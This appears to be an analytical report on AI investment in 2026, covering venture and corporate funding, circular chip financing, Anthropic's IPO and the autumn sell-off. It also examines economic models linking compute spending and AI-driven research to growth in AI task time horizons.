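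Young companies have found it easier to raise their first round of funding than the next one. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026), citing an analysis by the investment firm DataTribe, reports that the number of US seed rounds, usually a start-up's first, reached its highest level in about three years. The number of Series A rounds, which normally come next, has hardly changed since early 2025. A few years ago, a start-up typically needed about $1 million in yearly subscription revenue to raise a Series A. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong candidate closer to $3 million. Financing risk for an ordinary start-up can therefore rise even in a record year.

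### How much of it is venture capital

Nearly three quarters of the $110 billion investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026 came from two technology companies. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. None of the three is a conventional venture fund, and Amazon and Nvidia also agreed to supply OpenAI with computing power.

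The money that venture funds raise gives a rough idea of their part in the boom. KPMG found that 1,204 funds worldwide raised $157.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, enough to cover only about 22% of the $728 billion that went into companies. Some of the rest came from commitments that limited partners made in earlier years, but the gap is so wide that large companies, sovereign wealth funds and other investors must have supplied much of it. SVB describes record venture investment alongside one of the hardest fundraising markets in decades.

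US companies raised $187.25 billion over the nine months in rounds from seed to Series E, a narrower measure that leaves out the largest late rounds. This was nearly twice as much as a year earlier and slightly more than in the same part of 2021, the previous peak, but it was spread over about 4,700 deals, little more than half as many as in 2021. The total still includes some very large deals, as twelve companies raised more than $1 billion each in the third quarter alone. Ordinary venture capital has therefore grown quickly too, but it is much smaller than a figure like $700 billion suggests.

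This matters for a reversal because Amazon and Nvidia would decide whether to invest in OpenAI again based on their own profits and how much computing they hope to sell, not on pension funds' targets.

### Following one round

In November 2026, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to companies that supply computing or the parts for it, a good example of how money moves around the industry. Anthropic (2026) names the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The sale took place alongside Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

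1. The seven companies paid $83 a share, the same price as the public.
2. Anthropic rents computing from Google and Microsoft, as well as from Amazon, an earlier investor.
3. The cloud companies buy or design chips, and other firms buy chips to lease to Anthropic. Their orders go to companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.
4. The chip companies pay TSMC to manufacture chips and memory makers such as Micron for memory.

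Each investor can therefore get some of its money back as sales, which critics call circular financing. We can't trace particular dollars, because Anthropic pools their investments with money from customers and other investors.

Anthropic's cloud contracts are much larger than its cloud providers' investments in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, but it must pay whether or not it uses that capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that by October, Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and conditionally promised $20 billion more. Even if all $43 billion came back to Google, it would cover only about a third of the contract.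 For Amazon, which had invested $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, the figure is 30%. Customers, lenders and other investors have to provide the rest.

In a hypothetical deal of this kind, a chip company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the company's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make, so the chip company has spent a net $4 billion, but it reports $10 billion in sales and owns $10 billion of shares. The laboratory has $10 billion worth of chips, which can train models as well as any others. But if the laboratory fails, the chip company loses both the value of its shares and a large customer.

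Circular financing can therefore speed up frontier development, but it makes sales of chips and cloud services poor evidence of demand from AI users. Revenue from those users is better evidence. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue of $1.16 billion covered about half of its $2.33 billion compute bill. In the first half of 2026, its revenue of $16.3 billion exceeded its compute bill of $8.95 billion.

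### Adding venture money to corporate spending

World venture investment in the first nine months of 2026 was about $700 billion, roughly what Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to spend on capex in the whole year. The sum of the two, about $1.4 trillion, would not be the amount that went into AI even if all the venture money had gone to AI.

Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a laboratory. The laboratory pays it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends it on chips. The same $1 billion appears as venture investment, cloud revenue, capital expenditure and chip sales. Adding these figures gives $4 billion, although the money bought only $1 billion worth of chips.

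The total of venture investment and the four companies' capex also leaves out spending that falls in neither category. In a deal called Big Sky, for example, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. Broadcom announced another such deal, worth $63 billion, in late October. Earlier that month, Bloomberg had reported preparations for a $60 billion chip-financing package for Anthropic and other companies. The announcement and the Bloomberg report may describe the same deal at different stages, so adding the two amounts could again count the same money twice.

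Counting each chip once, when its first owner buys it, is a better way to measure compute growth than adding up funding. Funding totals are more useful for working out who would lose money in a crash.

Funding totals also give little indication of when the money will have an effect. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion at the end of June. Nearly all of the money was in the bank or in short-term investments, so it had not yet bought any research.

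### Revenue and what it pays for

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In 2026, it was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and, according to the company's investor website, $17 billion in the third. Revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter to the second and about 45% from the second to the third.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 included $72.4 billion in accounting charges on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If a note that cost $1 billion can be exchanged for shares now worth $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss, though it has paid nobody. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes these charges, was $693 million.

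Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's first-half compute bill, about two thirds. Serving customers took $2.4 billion. This supports the third link, as far as one company can, because when Anthropic gets more money for compute, much of it goes to frontier development. But Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, and it links its 2026 results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Money raised in late 2026 may therefore have little effect on its research until 2028.

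OpenAI has higher costs than Anthropic. Its operating loss in the most recent quarter was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, while Anthropic's was $567 million. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Financial Times.

Some larger revenue figures for OpenAI are annualised, meaning that revenue from a short period is scaled up to a full year. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. This is compatible with $35 billion for 2026, because revenue was much lower at the start of the year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualised the same way, is $68 billion.

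### Promises and debt

The laboratories have promised to pay for far more compute than they now use. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, about one and a half times the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company buying this far ahead could go bankrupt if its growth forecast is off by a year.

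Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments vary even more than venture totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over ten years with a MarketWatch figure of up to $807 billion. The Reuters figure comes from an earlier confidential document, and about 80% of it was money Anthropic would owe whether or not it used the computing. The MarketWatch figure includes spending that may never happen. Most of the computing does not exist yet, so neither figure is a debt in the ordinary sense.

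Actual borrowing is smaller but growing. At the end of June, Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes. It could borrow another $15 billion from banks and up to $77 billion through notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. In late October, Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion, and SpaceX, which has its own AI business, signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion. OpenAI also plans to borrow, but the main credit rating agencies have not yet rated it, which could make its loans more expensive.

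As lenders finance more of the build-out, it depends more on interest rates. A rise of two percentage points on $100 billion of debt adds $2 billion a year in interest, regardless of customer demand for the latest model.

### The autumn sell-off

Technology shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The PHLX index of chip companies' shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly below its 5 November close, according to Xinhua.

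Reporters cited a rise in interest rates and investors' doubts that companies could finance the build-out or earn enough from it. Reuters added that some investors feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. None of these explanations required AI to have stopped improving. Shares and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had already fallen steeply by late October.

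Companies that build or run data centres then had trouble listing their shares. *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, says that Switch, Nscale and SB Energy had delayed their listings, and that AirTrunk and Firmus had withdrawn or paused theirs. Some companies held back because they did not want to compete with Anthropic for investors' money, and Nscale also had to answer questions from the US stock market regulator. OpenAI moved its listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

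New listings had done badly even before the worst of the sell-off. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* reported in October that more than 100 companies that had listed in 2026 were down 4% on average, weighted by size and excluding the two largest. The Nasdaq 100 was up 20% at the time. The maker of the Oura health-tracking ring, which is not an AI infrastructure company, also postponed its listing. Part of the problem was therefore the market for new shares in general.

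Anthropic went ahead with its IPO. In early October, investors had valued it at up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after seeing more of its finances, and some talked of $1.1 trillion after the fall of 5 November. Yet Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. More than half of the institutions that bid got no shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, but had lost most or all of that gain by 1 December.

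Press reports give the size of Anthropic's share sale as $81.3 billion, $93.5 billion, $107.3 billion or $119.5 billion. The first figure is the original public offering, and the second includes extra shares the banks had an option to buy. The third and fourth add the $26 billion sale to suppliers to each of these. Comparisons with the previous record, SpaceX's listing in June, also depend on which figures are used. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* gives about $75 billion for that listing, while other reports give $86 billion.

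### Competition from open-weight models

Investors also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a free model is nearly as good as a paid one, the company that trained the paid one can't charge much for it and has a harder time repaying the investors who funded the training.

In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful and cheaper model, and Axios described a "first major crack" in confidence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then signed a public letter in favour of open-weight models, as did Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, but cheap models threaten it less than those investments might suggest, because it sells chips whichever model people run.

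A similar alarm in early 2025 was premature. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, the same Axios writer suggested the release could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on frontier laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much better models and increased their revenue many times over. The threat could still grow if customers decide that last year's models are good enough for most of their work.

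Open-weight competition would affect the third and fourth links differently. Lower prices leave the leading laboratories less money for research, but they make AI cheaper for the start-ups and firms that deploy it. OpenAI has cut the prices of its lower-cost models and told investors that usage rose as a result. Open-weight developers can also attract investment, as Moonshot did when it raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter.

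### Signs of lower private funding by early December

World venture investment fell 15% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to CB Insights. KPMG (2026) reported $227.4 billion for the second quarter, and its third-quarter figure was about 25% lower. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reported $332.9 billion for the first quarter.

AI investment seems to have fallen further. CB Insights counted $103 billion in the third quarter, down from an average of $196 billion in the first two. But without OpenAI and Anthropic, investment rose slightly, from an average of about $88 billion a quarter in the first half to about $93 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first half and $10 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic's $95 billion seems to have come entirely in the first half.

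The clearest warning is OpenAI's difficulty in closing its latest round. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early November it had reportedly secured $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). By 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. Its earlier rounds since ChatGPT had usually exceeded their targets.

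Even so, $1.25 trillion is almost 50% more than the valuation of about $850 billion at which investors bought into OpenAI in March. Some of OpenAI's trouble may also be specific to the company, since investors could compare its losses with Anthropic's, and Anthropic had just raised well over $100 billion from the same market. finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) reports that OpenAI still held more than $100 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September. That would cover seven more quarters of operating losses like the last one, although its spending on compute is likely to grow.

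Figures for November are scarce and mixed. European technology companies raised €11.9 billion, almost twice as much as in October, according to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026). A $5 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, made up 38% of that. Without it, the total would still have risen by over 20%, though the number of deals fell by 7%. In Israel, totals in Globes' *Israeli startups raised over $900m in November* (2026) imply that startups raised about $0.9 billion a month in October and November, compared with $1.2 billion a month earlier in the year. Figures for the latest months rely partly on press reports and may miss rounds that companies did not announce.

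November is also too early to show the full effect of the sell-off, because investors often agree on a round weeks or months before the company announces it. Worldwide figures for the fourth quarter will not appear until January 2027. They will be hard to interpret because Anthropic, previously one of the two largest fundraisers in the private market, is now a listed company, and the money it raises from the stock market will not count as venture capital. Any fall in venture totals may be partly due to this change.

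## Models that link spending to AI progress

Money speeds up frontier development only if it buys progress that would otherwise have come later. Funding records can't show this, so researchers build models that connect spending to compute, and compute to what AI systems can do. They use these models to test the third link of the claim. The models are short enough to work through by hand, so it is easy to see what their results depend on.

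These models need a measure of AI ability, and a common one is the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which comes from METR, a non-profit group in California that tests AI models. METR gives AI agents over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays experts to do most of them too. It then fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and an AI agent that completes a task is usually several times faster than a person.

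Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. The compute behind them also grew exponentially.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how the time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly. Their argument has three steps. Growth rates below are logarithmic, so something that doubles twice as often has twice the growth rate.

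1. The time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A:

   Y = F(A × C)

If a better training method produces the same model with half the compute, A doubles. The laboratory gains as much as if it had doubled its training compute.

2. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which need compute of their own, E. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of research:

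   dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

   Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio is steady only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, which means that

   growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a laboratory's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. The product A × C then grows at (1 + λ/β) × g. If Y also rises as a fixed power, γ, of that product, then

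   growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. If algorithms stayed the same, ten times as much training compute would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.45). In OpenAI's records for 2018 to 2025, the horizon grew about as fast as compute because algorithms also improved.

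If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every 7. Going from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings (2^7.4 ≈ 167). That would take about 52 months at the old pace and about 103 at the new one.

A single cut in compute sets a laboratory back much less than slower growth does. Suppose compute normally doubles every seven months. A laboratory that loses half its compute once, then grows at the old pace, ends up about seven months behind. The gap also takes time to open, because the laboratory keeps the algorithms it already has. If its growth rate halves instead, it falls further behind every year. The claim about a reversal therefore depends more on how long investors stay away than on how sharply they first pull back.

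### How strong the evidence is

Two exponential trends over the same years are weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two steady growth rates have a constant ratio. Staff numbers at AI laboratories also grew exponentially in that period.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested part of their model on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that the company trained with the same methods, so A stays fixed within each family while C changes. If Y is a power of A × C, the results should fall on straight lines when both axes are logarithmic, with the same slope in both families.

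Performance improved with compute at roughly the same rate across model families and tests. Across 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for a different starting level for each combination of model family and test. This rose to 95% when the researchers also allowed for Meta's inefficient use of compute in training its largest Llama model on no more text than its smallest.

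However, the lines flatten somewhat at the top. Most of the time horizons were also indirect estimates from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. More importantly, the test covers only training compute, so it can't show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. That progress accounts for about half of the growth the model predicts if λ/β is near 0.95, the value the researchers cite for OpenAI.

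They also checked what happens if human researchers matter as well as experiments. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth rate of compute halved, growth in the horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. If investors' withdrawal also slowed hiring, the fall would be closer to 50%.

To forecast the effect of a slowdown, the researchers used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, their model forecasts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow years. If the flattening in the test results is real, the delays are longer still, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

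### The time horizon in 2026

Time horizons have recently grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period but every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate about 50% higher.

Individual results are too noisy to support a much stronger conclusion. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours when OpenAI released it in August 2025. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would have reached about 5½ hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was 12 hours, but the range ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the lower end is consistent with no acceleration.

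The best models now solve almost everything METR gives them. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Time horizons also vary by type of work, and METR (2026) reported in a note on the measure's limits that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

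Evidence from other measures is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked for acceleration in four measures of ability. On three, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026. In that data, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI completed at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

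This evidence doesn't settle whether the proportional model is right. The delay it forecasts starts in 2028, so nobody can test that forecast yet. A faster-growing horizon is compatible with the model if the leading laboratories also expanded their research compute faster or moved compute from experiments into training.

### Why larger projects take longer

Whitfill and colleagues start from an assumed path for compute, but investors first have to turn money into compute. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that this step was slowing because each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the lead time. A small laboratory can rent chips within days, but a very large one has to wait for buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories.

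| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

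Longer lead times also slow down investors' decisions. As in staged financing, investors prefer to pay for one increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. If each tenfold increase takes three years, including the time to judge the results, three in a row take nine years. If each increase instead takes a year longer than the one before, the three take 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 years. The total delay is three years, although the last increase takes only two years longer than the first.

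OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035.

The estimate of a year per tenfold increase is rough, and elsewhere in the same article Epoch AI gives eight months and calls four months plausible. Elon Musk's xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal, and a developer can apply for permits before the money arrives. But training runs have become about 1.5 times as long each year since 2018, according to an estimate reported in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that rate, a three-month run would grow to 15 months in four years.

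Investors may also stop waiting for results. Commitments like Anthropic's contracts for future compute shorten the delay.

### Measured growth of computing capacity

Recent data support the lead-time argument only in part. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but that was during the rush after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI also found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant.

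The largest single data centres have grown faster. Epoch AI measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The capacity of the largest rose from about 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months.

Construction plans suggest that the pace will slow. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and the next site to exceed it, at 2 million, is not due until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but doubling every seven months would require about 6.5 million by then. In the meantime, companies are building several sites of around a million each, which adds to the world's total compute but not to the size of the largest site.

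Hyperion also shows how uncertain lead times are. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI expected it in late 2029 or 2030. The newer date could refer to an earlier stage of construction, or Meta may be building faster.

The growth rate also depends on what the chips are used for. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Agents must keep long documents and conversations in memory, and Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips are much better at this. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 chip can run eight times as much agent work as the older H200, but that the next generation brings only a 2.2-fold gain. When testers ran an actual model, the GB300 reached about half its calculated performance.

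The slower growth in computing speed is probably the better guide for training, but the faster growth matters more, at least while it lasts, for AI agents that write code or help with research.

### Why prices can rise before output

Extra money takes time to produce more chips. Suppose chip makers can deliver 5 million AI chips this year whatever the price, and buyers have $150 billion to spend, so each chip sells for $30,000. If buyers increase their budgets to $225 billion, they still get 5 million chips, but at $45,000 each. Manufacturers respond to the higher price by building new factories, and three years later they deliver 7.5 million chips at the old price of $30,000.

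The extra $75 billion a year buys the industry as a whole no additional compute for three years, and 50% more compute after that. Sellers often prefer long waiting lists to such large price rises, but waiting lists don't increase the supply of chips either.

The delay used to be shorter because the chip industry had spare capacity. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could easily switch factories to AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown about a thousandfold. As manufacturers run out of factories that are easy to switch, further growth depends more on building new ones.

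Spending figures roughly fit this explanation. Five large technology companies spent 118% more on capex in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Heffernan reports that AI chips' computing performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these figures would imply that companies were adding about 3.2 times as much computing capacity as a year earlier (2.18 × 1.49), but the measured trend is about 2.5 times. Higher prices for scarce parts could explain some of the difference, as could payments for buildings and power lines for chips that will not be installed until 2027 or later.

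The delay applies to cuts in spending as well as increases. If investors spent less, chips already on order would still arrive, and prices would probably fall before the amount of compute did.

### The $25 trillion optimum

In some economic models, the optimal investment in AI is far larger than what anyone is investing. Epoch AI's GATE model links spending on compute to the share of human work that AI can do, and that share to economic growth. It then calculates how much society should invest now to be best off over time. The result is about $25 trillion, roughly 27 times what the five companies would spend in a year at their latest rate.

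A simple calculation shows why the figure is so large. Suppose the world's workers earn $55 trillion a year, and AI could do a third of their work at little further cost. That work would be worth about $18 trillion a year, so an investment of $25 trillion would pay for itself in under 18 months.

Epoch AI itself calls the GATE result dubious. The returns are deeply uncertain, and overestimating them at this scale would be extremely costly, so investors would rather invest in stages. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. GATE also doesn't explicitly model steps that must happen in sequence. A chip factory takes four to five years from planning to production, and most of its machines can't be installed until the building is ready.

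GATE is still useful for separating what AI might be worth from how quickly money can speed up its development. Even if the benefits justify spending $25 trillion, most of that money would only raise prices if it were spent this year, because there would not be enough to buy.

Revenue caps spending at a lower level for companies that can't keep borrowing. The forum post *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40–50 billion to build, or $10–15 billion a year to rent. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could each reach about $100 billion in yearly revenue without much better models, enough to pay for about 5 gigawatts each. If the recent trend continues, a single training system will need that much power by 2028, leaving none to serve customers. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was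 $81 billion in October 2026, already close to the post's figure. If revenue keeps growing quickly, the cap will rise.

### What could loosen the link

Progress might depend less on spending than these models suggest. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They said AI that speeds up AI research could cause the acceleration. Each change in the table would make a different assumption of the models false.

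| Change | Assumption it would break |
|---|---|
| Chips become cheaper for the same performance | Compute grows only when spending does |
| Researchers find better algorithms without large experiments | Algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute |
| AI does much of the research | The supply of research labour does not limit progress |

#### Cheaper computation

If spending stopped growing, laboratories could still buy more compute each year because chips keep improving. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, its compute would have grown about 3.3-fold (2.2 × 1.49), doubling every seven months. With a constant yearly budget, its compute would have grown only 1.49-fold. The time horizon would then grow at about a third of its usual rate, doubling every 21 months.

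Whitfill and colleagues already assume in their forecast that performance per dollar will keep improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Cheaper chips would therefore shorten the delay they predict only if prices fell faster than they did in those years. If a shortage pushed chip prices up, the delay would be longer.

#### Better algorithms

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides recent progress into three parts. Training compute for the largest models grew about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, added another factor of three. Together, these had the same effect each year as increasing training compute more than thirtyfold.

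If training compute stopped growing but the other improvements continued at the same pace, a time horizon that used to double every 7 months would double about every 12. Those other improvements together produce a ninefold gain each year, which is about 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The proportional model's forecast is much gloomier. It assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute. If the compute for experiments stopped growing too, new ideas would become harder to find faster than researchers could compensate, and the time horizon would eventually stop growing exponentially.

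We can't determine from the historical data which answer is closer to the truth, because algorithms and compute improved together. Even the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37. If a laboratory kept finding better methods for several years with the same number of chips, that would be strong evidence that ideas depend less on compute than their model assumes.

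#### AI that does AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and the supply of researchers doesn't. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They examined internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

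Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It roughly guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

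Progress sped up while the growth of training compute did not, which conflicts with the proportional model. The model could still hold if compute for experiments had grown much faster, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

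The public result is also sensitive to the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

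Individual workers report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

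A large gain for each researcher can still produce a small gain for the whole laboratory. Whitfill and colleagues give a version of their model in which research depends on both experimental compute and labour, L:

research input = E^0.33 × L^0.67

If a one-time gain from AI made every researcher 12 times as productive and compute stayed on its old path, the paper's estimates for OpenAI imply that the time horizon would eventually be about twice as long as it would have been otherwise (12^(0.67 × 0.95 × 0.45) ≈ 2). That equals about seven months of ordinary progress. Progress would stay faster only if researcher productivity kept multiplying.

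It could do so if AI replaced researchers entirely. Better algorithms would then let the same chips do more research, which would lead to still better algorithms. In the model, each round of improvement would be 0.64 times the size of the last, which is labour's weight multiplied by λ/β (0.67 × 0.95). Because the gains would shrink each round, progress would settle at a little over twice its old pace if compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year. If λ/β were 1.5 instead of 0.95, the product would be just above 1 and progress would keep accelerating. The available estimates are not precise enough to rule that out.

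Tests of AI agents working alone have been less impressive than METR's results at Anthropic. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, enough to pay for a 4% improvement at the human rate. The best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and two of the others made no real progress.

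These results are more compatible with the findings at Anthropic than they seem. The contest agents worked without people, whereas METR was told that AI at Anthropic mainly assists human researchers. An AI can save an expert weeks of programming even if it can't choose good research directions. The contest also started from code that volunteers had improved many times, and its agents used older models than those inside Anthropic.

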